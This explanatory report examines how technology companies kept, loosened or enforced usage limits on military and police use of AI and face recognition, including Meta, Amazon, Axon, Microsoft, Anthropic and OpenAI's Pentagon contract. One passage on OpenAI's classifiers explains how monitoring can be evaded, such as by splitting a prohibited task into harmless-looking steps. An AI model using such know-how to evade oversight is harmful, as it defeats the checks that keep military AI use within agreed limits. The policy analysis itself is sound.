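Meta kept its ban on military use of its Llama AI models but exempted selected customers. The models' acceptable use policy prohibits military, warfare and espionage uses, which it lists among activities that carry a risk of death or bodily harm. On 4 November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that American defence and national security agencies could use Llama anyway, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. The uses he described ranged from summarising aircraft maintenance documents to work much closer to combat, such as helping to plan operations and find an adversary's weaknesses.

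Clegg argued that the United States and its allies would be safer and richer if the world built on American open models instead of Chinese ones. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an old version of Llama into a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that the researchers had no permission to do this, but it could not have stopped them, because anyone can download Llama's weights and run the model on their own computers, where Meta cannot see what they do with it.

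The best argument for what Meta did is that a written ban on a downloadable model restrains only people who are inclined to obey it. The rule was keeping Lockheed Martin from using Llama while Chinese military researchers ignored it. The argument is incomplete because Meta had chosen to release the weights and presumably knew about this weakness when it wrote the ban. The policy's stated reason for the ban was the risk of death or bodily harm, and nothing had made military use less likely to cause either.

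Meta announced the exception openly, which OpenAI had not done with its deletion. In September 2025, Meta extended the exception to several more allies in Europe and Asia, and to NATO and the European Union. But someone who read only the acceptable use policy would not have known that a growing list of armed forces was exempt from it.

### Amazon's pause on police use of face recognition

Google, OpenAI and Meta all loosened their rules around the time military customers were becoming valuable. Amazon, by contrast, kept its limit in place past the original deadline.

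Amazon's image analysis service, Rekognition, can compare one face with others. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through it and got 28 false matches with mug shots. Amazon disputed the test. Civil rights groups and some of Amazon's own investors kept urging it to stop selling face recognition to the police (Fortune, 2020). In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd and days after IBM had left the face recognition business, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition.

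In a two-paragraph blog post, Amazon said it hoped the one-year pause "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". It based the pause on a gap in the law and did not concede that Rekognition was inaccurate. Part of Amodei's argument on surveillance six years later also relied on a gap in the law.

Congress passed no such rules within the year. In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause "until further notice", according to The Express Tribune's *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Amazon did not explain why. It had promised only a twelve-month pause and could have resumed sales in June 2021 without breaking its word, so it did more than it had promised.

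The pause that Amazon first wrote into its service terms was narrower than the one it had announced in June 2020. The announcement covered "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology", with exceptions for groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* checked archived copies of the terms. On 24 June 2020, two weeks after the announcement, they did not mention the moratorium. By 26 June they did, but only for police use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations.

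In January 2024, a Justice Department inventory showed that the Federal Bureau of Investigation was using Amazon's Rekognition. The FBI's project, named Tyr, was to search lawfully acquired images and videos for "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information". Finding a gun in a photograph does not require face recognition, so Amazon's moratorium on police use of face recognition may not have applied to the project, but the FBI wouldn't comment on which features it could use. When Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, Amazon answered that it had imposed one on "police departments" and that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false".

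That is probably true of the contract terms, but someone who had read only the 2020 blog post would reasonably have thought the FBI counted as police.

A former employee has also accused Amazon of breaking even the narrower promise. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that Charles Forrest alleged in a British lawsuit that the company had sold Rekognition's face recognition to UK law enforcement. Amazon denied this and said it did not let police use face comparison. Outsiders have little evidence beyond the two sides' statements, because only Amazon and its customers can see who uses which feature.

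According to Amazon, the pause was still in place in 2024. It may have lasted partly because it cost Amazon little revenue. Police face recognition could only ever have been a small part of such a large company's sales, so in the terms of the incentive model, Amazon had little to gain from dropping the promise and risked serious embarrassment. It may also have helped that the condition was public. Anyone can check whether Congress has passed a law, so Amazon could not have declared the condition met by consulting its own engineers.

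### Axon's test of reliability

Axon's decision is the closest precedent for Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons. Axon refused a use because it judged the technology not yet reliable enough, and later revisited that use.

Axon makes Tasers and body cameras. In 2018 its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that face recognition was not accurate enough to support operational decisions, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. In June 2019 the company's ethics board, a group of outside advisers, also reported that the technology was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use on body-worn cameras".

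The board also said police should not use face recognition on the cameras until it had become far more accurate and worked equally well on everyone, regardless of race, ethnicity, gender or other identity. The board set no numerical threshold for either requirement, but they are still more exact than anything Amodei said about weapons. Axon accepted the recommendation. It said it would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time" and that its researchers would keep studying the technology.

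In 2019, some critics thought reliability was the wrong basis for restricting facial recognition. Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* argued that cameras meant to hold officers to account would become tools of mass surveillance, however well they recognised faces. If that objection is right, better accuracy makes the problem worse, because it makes the cameras more effective for surveillance. Axon had accepted a condition about accuracy, which did not commit it to anything on mass surveillance.

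On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of face recognition on body cameras. The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* reports that the trial began the next day with up to 50 officers. The Edmonton Police Service said it was the first force in the world to test Axon's version. The cameras compared the faces they recorded with two watch lists. One covered 6,341 people the police had flagged for reasons such as violence or risk of escape, and the other covered 724 people with serious criminal warrants.

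Smith explained the decision in a post on the company's site, *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*. Smith (2025) wrote that the technology "has become significantly more accurate", that rules for overseeing it were clearer, and that police continued to want it. The post includes figures on public opinion, such as the 78% of American adults who think face recognition could help find missing people, but none on accuracy. It gives no error rate from Axon's five years of laboratory work, no comparison with 2019 and no breakdown by race or sex. Axon also declined to name the company that had made the recognition software, so outsiders could not look up how it had performed elsewhere.

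Axon came close to admitting that the second half of the board's condition had not been met. It told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado, that distance, lighting and camera angle affect all face recognition and "can disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals". Barry Friedman, a law professor who chaired the ethics board in 2019 and resigned in 2022 over another product, said Axon should publish its evaluations. He wanted more evidence that the technology had improved since the board's report.

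Face recognition very likely had improved in those six years. But "significantly more accurate" covers a wide range of outcomes, as a calculation with the real watch lists and otherwise invented figures shows. Together the two lists had 7,065 entries. Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, and call that rate *f*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off at least one false match is

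1 − (1 − *f*)^7,065 ≈ 0.7%

Suppose officers' cameras record 10,000 people, 10 of whom are on a list. The software produces about 70 false matches and at most 10 correct ones, so at least seven in every eight alerts are wrong. If the false-match rate *f* were ten times lower, there would be only about 7 false matches, and most alerts could be right. A company could truthfully call either system a great improvement on 2019. If *f* were twice as high for darker-skinned people, those not on the list would be twice as likely to be falsely matched as other people not on it.

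Smith promised to tune the system so that it would very rarely pick out the wrong person, even if that meant missing some people on the lists. Any face recognition system will give fewer false matches if it is set to require a closer resemblance. Someone would need both the rate of false matches and the rate of misses to judge whether the system is better or just stricter.

Axon can fairly defend the trial, which it called "early-stage field research". A company that means to honour a reliability condition has to test for reliability at some point, and laboratory tests can't show how software copes with a moving camera in an Edmonton winter. The officers didn't learn of matches during their shifts. Trained staff reviewed the matches later, and the police said they would delete the still images afterwards. The board had said that face recognition should not be "deployed" until it improved,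 and Axon had said that it would not sell it, so a small trial without live alerts arguably broke neither undertaking.

Axon did not say what result would count as a failure, which weakens this defence. Smith's "guiding test" was that "the benefits must outweigh the cost and risks". He presented the company's commitment as unchanged, but this standard differs from the one in 2019. Under the board's version, unequal performance across races was enough to rule the technology out, while under Smith's, the product's benefits could outweigh it.

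Competition doesn't explain the timing very well. Axon's nearest rival, Motorola Solutions, told the Associated Press that it could also add face recognition to body cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively. It did not rule out doing so in the future.

Outside checks on the trial were weak. Edmonton's police commission had reviewed the plan in September without objecting. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the force's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement, and her office warned that she had not approved the trial. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need her approval.

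The missing information came out slowly. In April 2026, Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that the software came from Corsight AI. Police in Essex, England, had temporarily paused their use of Corsight's software after an initial assessment pointed to possible demographic bias. The British Standards Institution, however, had given the company a mark of approval after an independent assessment. People in Edmonton could have used this kind of evidence in December. A fault had also stopped all matching in the Edmonton trial for a week.

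The chair of the police commission said the force would report on the trial before anyone took a further step. Meanwhile, in October 2026, Axon announced a new camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and room for "current and future AI features" (Axon, 2026). Axon did not mention face recognition in the announcement, but the camera will make face recognition easier to add later. By then, Axon will have paid for the hardware and police forces will have bought it.

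### Microsoft's enforcement against an Israeli military unit

Microsoft's case is rarer because the company acted against a customer. Its standard terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and its president, Brad Smith, said Microsoft had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades.

In August 2025, *The Guardian* and the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft kept its other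 contracts with the Israeli military, including its cybersecurity work.

An earlier review of Microsoft's Israeli military contracts, announced in May 2025, found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people or had broken the company's terms. Microsoft explained that it does not read customers' content, so both reviews relied largely on its own business records and on what people told it. Smith thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

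A written limit was already in force, but a customer appears to have breached it on a vast scale until journalists found out. According to *The Guardian*, the unit moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article, several weeks before the company disabled anything. Disabling the services still deprived the unit of a supplier and showed other customers that Microsoft would enforce the term. Microsoft could turn the services off because they ran in its own data centres, a means of enforcement that Anthropic lacks with Claude Gov.

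Employee protest probably helped. Workers had campaigned for months against the Israeli contracts, and Microsoft had fired several of them. It is also easier for an American company to cut off part of a foreign army than to refuse the Pentagon. Israel could take its business elsewhere, but it could not exclude Microsoft from American government contracts.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

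Another revision concerned neither weapons nor surveillance, but it is relevant because Anthropic made it while maintaining its two usage limits despite the Pentagon's opposition.

When Anthropic introduced the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to pause training or delay the release of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell short of what those models required. The promise did not depend on what other companies were doing. A version from October 2024 added a narrow exception. If a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without proper safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own requirements, on the reasoning that its model would then add little to the danger. It would have to disclose the change publicly.

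Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Under the new version, the company would delay a dangerous model if it believed that it was clearly ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It no longer promised to stop if others were level with it or ahead. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strictest safeguards have moved to the industry recommendations.

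Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that no one would be helped if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors went ahead. The company also said that the science of testing models was less conclusive than it had hoped, that governments had become less interested in regulation, and that no company could meet some of the highest security requirements without government help.

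These reasons are honest, and some are persuasive, but Anthropic could have foreseen them in 2023, when it already had competitors and no guarantee of regulation. It had presented the policy partly as a way to start a race to the top, in which rivals would copy its promises. Several rivals did publish their own frameworks, but these weren't strong enough for Anthropic to consider a unilateral pause safe.

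Anthropic published the revised policy with an explanation, and its rules required the board to approve the change. The new version also added duties that the old one lacked, including regular public reports on the risks from Anthropic's models and a published list of safety goals. Someone who values transparency might reasonably prefer it. But the new promise exempts cases where stopping would let a rival get ahead, and those were the cases where the old promise mattered most.

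The timing can support opposite conclusions about whether the two usage limits will last. Anthropic's leaders gave up a central safety commitment because of competition in the same week that they refused to give up the limits, despite serious consequences. This suggests that they care more about the limits than their willingness to drop other commitments would imply. But they had now also accepted that rivals' actions can be a good enough reason to drop a promise.

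### What the cases have in common

| Limit | Reason for it | What happened | How the public learned | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: weapons and surveillance, 2018 | Principle | Deleted, February 2025 | Press noticed the deletion | Supplies the Pentagon |
| OpenAI: military use | Risk of physical harm | Deleted, January 2024; weapons ban kept | Press noticed the deletion | Supplies the Pentagon |
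| Meta: military use of Llama | Risk of death or injury | Exception for US defence, November 2024 | Company announcement | Exception extended to more allies, 2025 |
| Amazon: police face recognition, 2020 | Gap in the law | Extended indefinitely, 2021 | Company announcement; narrower wording only in the terms | In force in 2024, by Amazon's account |
| Axon: face matching on body cameras, 2019 | Unreliability | Field trial, December 2025 | Announced a day before it began | Police to report before any further step |
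| Microsoft: mass surveillance of civilians | Principle | Enforced, September 2025 | Press investigation, then company statement | Some services to one unit disabled |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind, 2023 | Risk of catastrophe | Rewritten, February 2026 | New text and explanation published | Delay depends on Anthropic's lead |

In every case the company made the decision itself, and no customer, employee or member of the public had a right to block it. Journalists were the main check. They discovered both deletions and the breach that Microsoft missed, which suggests that a change has a good chance of going unnoticed if no journalist reports on it.

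Companies rarely loosened a limit for the same reason they had given for adopting it. Google cited competition, which it had not mentioned in 2018. OpenAI and Meta never argued that military use had become less dangerous. Axon did cite its original reason again, but it offered no measurements and added police demand and public opinion, which were not part of the board's condition. If Anthropic's weapons limit ends in the same way, the company will probably say that its models have become much more reliable, and people would need to ask for the error rates to check that claim.

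The two limits that held up best, Amazon's and Microsoft's, both concerned surveillance, and neither blocked something the American military wanted. The three limits on military use were all loosened or dropped as the Pentagon became a more attractive customer. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is the exception, and that refusal was less than a year old when the company's revised usage policy took effect.

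These cases can't show how often such promises fail. They are well known because something newsworthy happened, and a limit that a company has kept for ten years, or waived in a confidential contract, would not have made the news.

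## Contract terms and technical controls that enforce a limit

A limit restrains a customer only if its wording covers the use and someone notices the use and can act on it. Microsoft could cut off the Israeli unit because the unit's data sat in Microsoft's own data centres. OpenAI built its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon around the same kind of control, while Anthropic had relied on a contract that named two prohibited uses. Anthropic's contract had stronger wording than OpenAI's agreement but left the company less able to notice a prohibited use and act on it.

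### Anthropic's limits once Claude Gov was running

Anthropic's terms for military work ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, even where the law allowed them. But these terms reached the Department of War through other companies. The Department had used Claude Gov since March 2025 on platforms run by Anthropic's partners, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that those partners had agreed to the usage policy. If an officer broke a rule, Anthropic's most direct complaint would probably have been against a partner that wanted to keep the Department as a customer.

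Anthropic was also unlikely to learn of a breach. Its safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. But the company could not see the prompts sent to Claude Gov or the monitor's risk scores, so a request to profile a million Americans could receive the highest score without anyone at Anthropic finding out.

Even if a journalist had told Anthropic about a breach, the company could not have switched the model off. A deployed Claude model is static: it does not learn or change with use. Anthropic cannot alter it remotely or send out a patch, as it could with ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the Department and the cloud providers then test before approving. Anthropic only responds to feedback and requests during those tests.

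These facts emerged in response to Emil Michael's memorandum justifying the government's supply chain risk designation, in which he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic produced evidence that it lacked the access to do so, which the government did not rebut. But a supplier would need much the same access to enforce a usage restriction, so the evidence also showed that Anthropic could not stop the Department from doing the two things Anthropic had prohibited.

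Training is a partial exception because its effects stay in the model after delivery, so a model trained to decline certain requests will also decline them in a sealed military facility. But nothing public shows that Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse either use, and the District Court found the company "incapable of enforcing" the policy technologically. Training would also be an imprecise way to enforce these limits, since a model asked to rank possible targets often can't detect whether a person will check the list.

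Anthropic's main remaining leverage was that it could decline to supply future models. This mattered because models become outdated quickly, but the Department could keep using the version it had.

### OpenAI's weapons clause

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, lists three red lines: its models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI said it would protect these red lines by hosting its models only in the cloud, running its own safeguards, keeping security-cleared employees involved, and writing limits into the contract. It claimed that these measures gave the agreement more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

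The contract lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that law, regulation, or Department policy reserves for a person.

The clause is therefore much narrower than the red line. OpenAI announced that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons, but the Department agreed to this only where another rule already prohibits such use. The promise still has some value, because an officer who broke the underlying rule would also breach the contract and give OpenAI grounds to end it. But Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that OpenAI's contract would allow a use that complies with existing law and Pentagon policy, while the terms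 Anthropic wanted would prohibit it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

How much the weapons clause prohibits depends on whether any rule requires human control. The obvious candidate is DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which OpenAI's contract cites. But the Congressional Research Service explains that the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a human in the loop. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that, contrary to some news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right amount of human judgment varies with the circumstances.

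The directive is more demanding about engineering. Testers must show that a weapon's hardware and software work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls readily. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote in a June letter to Hegseth that the directive also confines weapons to a geographic area and ensures that someone can terminate their operation. The directive also requires review by senior officials, but the Department can waive most of that review for urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

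A weapon that passes the tests and the review may therefore choose its own targets. If so, the contract OpenAI signed already allowed something that the company's red line forbids.

A Department official gave a more reassuring account in June 2026, telling NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). If the Department were bound by that interpretation, the clause would prohibit a good deal. OpenAI could quote the remark in an argument, but it was made to a reporter, and the directive itself sets a looser standard.

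### Whether the contract fixes the rules of February 2026

OpenAI wrote that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that the Department would therefore have to follow the current standards even if the government later changed them.

Only one date in the published clauses might tie the contract to a particular version of a policy. It appears in a sentence that cites Directive 3000.09 as "dtd 25 January 2023" and requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. The sentence on human control has no date. It applies wherever policy "requires" such control, which most naturally means the policy in force when the question comes up. The surveillance clause includes years, as in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but these are part of the laws' names. Congress has amended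 that act many times, and nobody takes its title to mean the 1978 text.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, went through the weapons paragraph clause by clause and concluded that OpenAI was mistaken. They think even the dated sentence describes the directive without creating an obligation. Their reading may be too strict, because a court could take "must undergo" as a duty and the date as a sign that the parties meant the 2023 version. Even then, OpenAI would have fixed only a duty to test weapons, with no requirement to keep a person in control of them.

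Howard and Versweyveld also rely on a line of Supreme Court cases, some of which fit better than others. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railway had given a couple free travel for life to settle an injury claim. Congress later banned free passes, and the Court held that the couple could no longer enforce the agreement. The law had become stricter in that case, whereas the worry about OpenAI's contract is that the rules will become looser. A customer can promise to do less than the law allows without restricting Congress, and Anthropic's two limits were promises of that kind.

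*United States v. Winstar* (1996) is a closer precedent. Regulators had promised healthy savings banks favourable accounting rules if they took over failing ones, but Congress then abolished those rules. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", which Howard and Versweyveld say the Court interpreted as a duty to obey the law as it changed. "Applicable law" in OpenAI's contract probably also means the law as it changes.

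However, the banks won because the government had taken on the risk that the rules would change. The government can apparently promise to pay if a change in the law defeats a bargain, provided the contract is clear enough. Howard and Versweyveld are more doubtful, arguing that a "freezing clause", which expressly fixes the law as of the signing date, might be unenforceable against the United States because courts generally don't hold the government liable for how its public and general acts affect its contracts.

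OpenAI can also point to what it intended the contract to mean. On X, a user asked Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, whether the Department took "applicable law" to mean the law as it stood when the contract was signed. Mulligan replied that "we intended it to mean" that, which answered for OpenAI but not for the Department. A shared understanding could help OpenAI in court, but its own unwritten intention would count for little.

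The contract could have excluded later policy changes with a few words, such as "as in force on 27 February 2026, regardless of later changes". OpenAI's 2 March amendment added no such wording. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Howard and Versweyveld, points out that the Department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract, so another clause might exclude later changes, though the company would have had every reason to quote it. On the published wording, OpenAI's claim is doubtful for testing and almost certainly wrong for human control.

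### The order to rewrite the directive

Three months later the White House ordered such a change. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the policy behind OpenAI's weapons clause, and told him to review it every year after that. Scharre (2023) points out in *NOTEWORTHY* that the 2023 version was the directive's first major update since 2012.

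Gallego asked Hegseth how the Department would manage the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS that he was not as concerned because he trusted the military to put reliability first. His point is reassuring about malfunctions but less relevant to weapons that work as intended without human supervision.

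The deadline fell on 3 September, and by early December no new version appeared to be public. The Department may still have replaced the old one, because it has to tell Congress about a change but not the public. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review process into law.

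Even if the text has not changed, officials may not follow it closely. A congressional watchdog found that AI weapons and other projects did not always adhere closely to the Pentagon's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Those guidelines are broader than Directive 3000.09, but OpenAI's contract relies on the same institution to police itself. The Pentagon's latest budget request also proposed cutting its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

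OpenAI's account of the contract records only the amendment of 2 March. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* says that on 1 May the Department announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's terms changed again as a result.

### Bought data and the surveillance wording

Many phone apps record where the phone is, and data brokers buy and resell these records. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain long-term location records from a phone company. Government agencies have argued that buying similar records from brokers is not a search and so needs no warrant. A contract that only requires the government to obey the Fourth Amendment therefore does little to stop it from analysing data it has bought.

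OpenAI's original wording had this weakness. It required the Department to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order and the Department's own directives, and it prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information". A government lawyer could argue that this prohibition covers almost no real programme, because almost every programme has some constraint, such as an approved list of search terms or a date for deleting the records. The lawyer could also argue that records anyone can buy are not private.

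OpenAI first responded to such criticism by saying that the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. This did not address Amodei's objection that analyzing purchased data is legal. If the Department did not count that analysis as mass surveillance, it could sincerely give OpenAI this assurance and still do what Amodei feared.

The amendment of 2 March was an improvement. It prohibits the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Department also accepted that this rules out deliberately tracking or monitoring them by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The amendment is more explicit about bought data than a bare ban on mass surveillance. It is also broader in one respect, because it prohibits deliberately tracking even one American.

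The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave the largest gap. Intelligence agencies distinguish between the people they target and the people whose information they collect incidentally. Suppose a military unit buys the location records of five million phones in an American port city to find a foreign agent. The model examines every phone's movements and flags 40 that passed near a certain warehouse. The Department could say that it was deliberately tracking only one foreigner. A critic could answer that it had deliberately used the model to analyse the movements of millions of Americans.

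A smaller problem is that brokers often sell location records under a device number instead of a name, so the Department might claim that a record is not "identifiable" until someone links it to a person. But that link is easy to make when a phone spends every night at the same address. Another is that the new clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean that the ban prohibits only what those laws already prohibit. The sentence on bought data makes this reading less plausible, because under it that sentence would add almost nothing.

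OpenAI also reported the Department's assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This keeps the system away from some of the agencies best equipped to analyse such data. But OpenAI gave the assurance in its own words, not in the clauses it quoted, and the two parties can sign a new agreement at any time.

### Cloud hosting, classifiers and cleared staff

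OpenAI argues that its technical controls matter more than the contract's wording. It criticised other laboratories for reducing their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies, and the District Court's findings about Claude Gov largely support this criticism. OpenAI keeps the model in the cloud and runs classifiers, which are programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and flag possible violations. It says this will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

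The company can probably verify less than that suggests, because a classifier can process a request but often has no information about its purpose. A request to find which phones were at two addresses on the same night looks the same whether the phones belong to foreign agents or to American protesters. An analyst could also divide a prohibited task into steps that each look harmless, or do the revealing step in other software.

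OpenAI's cleared engineers and researchers could supply some of the missing context. The company describes them as "in the loop", but does not say whether they review individual uses or can stop one. They also depend on the customer, the government, which grants their security clearances and can withdraw them. If one of them found a violation, secrecy law would prevent them from taking classified evidence to a journalist, which is how Microsoft learned about Unit 8200.

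OpenAI's main argument on weapons is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself (edge deployment), which its contract does not provide. This is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio link. But if the link works, a model in a data centre could choose targets and send their locations to drones that need only simple software to fly there.

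CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. Armed forces already use large models in roles close to this. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. If a commander stopped requiring people to approve its targets, such a system would become autonomous even with the model still in the cloud. OpenAI would then have to rely on its classifiers and on a clause that depends on the Department's policy.

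In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with Anthropic, and his own company had far less ability to see what the military was doing. The phrase is too harsh as long as OpenAI can still block requests and withdraw the service.

NSPM-11 casts doubt on whether AI companies can keep using technical controls to enforce their limits. In it, Trump directed national security agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A classifier that blocks requests can prevent use, and a company that hosts a model can disable it.

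OpenAI could reply that the Department approved these controls when it signed the contract. That may be enough, but the order can be read to mean that approval excuses only modifications, and OpenAI might need new approval each time it updated a classifier. If the Department applied the order strictly, OpenAI would lose most of what distinguishes its arrangement from Anthropic's. Nothing public shows whether the Department has asked OpenAI to change anything.

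### What a company can do about a breach

OpenAI says it "could terminate" the contract if the government violated the terms. Because OpenAI hosts the models, ending the contract would stop the Department from using them. Anthropic could not have stopped the Department from using Claude Gov by ending its own contract.

OpenAI would first have to show that a breach had occurred, and the vague wording makes that difficult. If the Department says that a programme is lawful and follows its current policy, OpenAI has little basis beyond the surveillance amendment for claiming a breach. It may also be unable to leave the contract immediately. Standard federal procurement contracts require a supplier to keep working while a dispute is resolved, and OpenAI has not published the terms that would show whether this applies to its agreement.

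Termination is also drastic because it would take the system away from logistics staff and medics as well as from the unit that broke the rule, so a company would hesitate to use it over one ambiguous programme. Microsoft disabled particular services for one unit and kept its other contracts. OpenAI may be able to do something similar by using its safeguards to block one kind of request while the rest of the service continues. This makes its control over the safeguards more useful in practice than its right to end the contract.

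A lawsuit would achieve less, because contract damages compensate a company for its own losses, and OpenAI would lose very little money if the Department used its model to watch Americans. The people under surveillance would have the real grievance, but they would struggle to enforce a contract they are not parties to. The court that hears most large contract claims against the federal government also mainly awards money and seldom orders an agency to stop an activity.

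### Which controls survive a change of mind

A company may stop wanting a limit, or the customer may decide to do what it prohibits. How well the controls in the two agreements work depends on which of these happens.

| Control | If the company changes its mind | If the Department changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Named prohibitions (Anthropic) | Fail, because the company can waive them | Survive on paper, but the company cannot detect or stop a breach |
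| Human control where law or policy requires it (OpenAI) | Survives, because those rules bind the Department anyway | Fails where the Department can rewrite the policy; statutes survive |
| Ban on deliberate tracking of Americans (OpenAI) | Fails, because the parties can amend it | Survives, subject to interpretation |
| Cloud hosting and classifiers (OpenAI) | Fail, because the company runs them | Survive unless the company gives way or the Department changes supplier |
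| Cleared staff (OpenAI) | Fail, because the company can reassign them | Fail if the government withdraws their clearances |
| Right to terminate (OpenAI) | Fails, because the company will not use it | Survives, if the company can show a breach |
| Training in a model already delivered | Survives until a new model replaces it | Survives unless users find a way around it |

Cleared staff are the weakest of these controls because either side can remove them without the other's agreement. Training is the only control with some chance of surviving both changes, but it lasts only as long as the model does. Neither company has shown that its military models refuse the uses it prohibits.

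A company could combine the two designs by explicitly naming the prohibited uses, as Anthropic did, and hosting the system itself so that it can block individual uses, as OpenAI says it can. The Department could not then escape the limit by rewriting its own policy, and the company would have a reasonable chance of noticing and stopping a violation. The Department would have to either persuade the company to lift the limit or find another supplier.

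Such a contract would still offer no protection if the company and the Department both wanted to allow the restricted use. They could amend the clause and switch off the classifier without telling anyone else, leaving only the limits set by law.

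## Government pressure on companies that keep their limits

If an AI company keeps a limit that the US government wants removed, the government can do more than switch suppliers. It can write the term it prefers into every contract, reward rivals that accept it, shut the company out of other firms' defence work, and threaten to compel supply. The Department of War did or threatened all four in Anthropic's case. By autumn 2026, two federal courts had reached different conclusions about how much of this was legal.

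### What the pressure cost Anthropic

The "any lawful use" term that Hegseth ordered into every AI contract did little damage by itself, but it made a compromise harder. An official who let Anthropic keep its two limits could now expect the next supplier to ask for the same. Bargaining continued after the order, and Michael and Amodei were still trading drafts in March.

Losing the Department's business to rivals was a larger cost, but a limited one, since Anthropic's 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years.

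Exclusion threatened far more than that. Trump had told every federal agency to drop Claude, and Hegseth had told every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened over the next four weeks. Treasury, the State Department and others began cutting off Claude within days, and a nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, even though that work had nothing to do with weapons.

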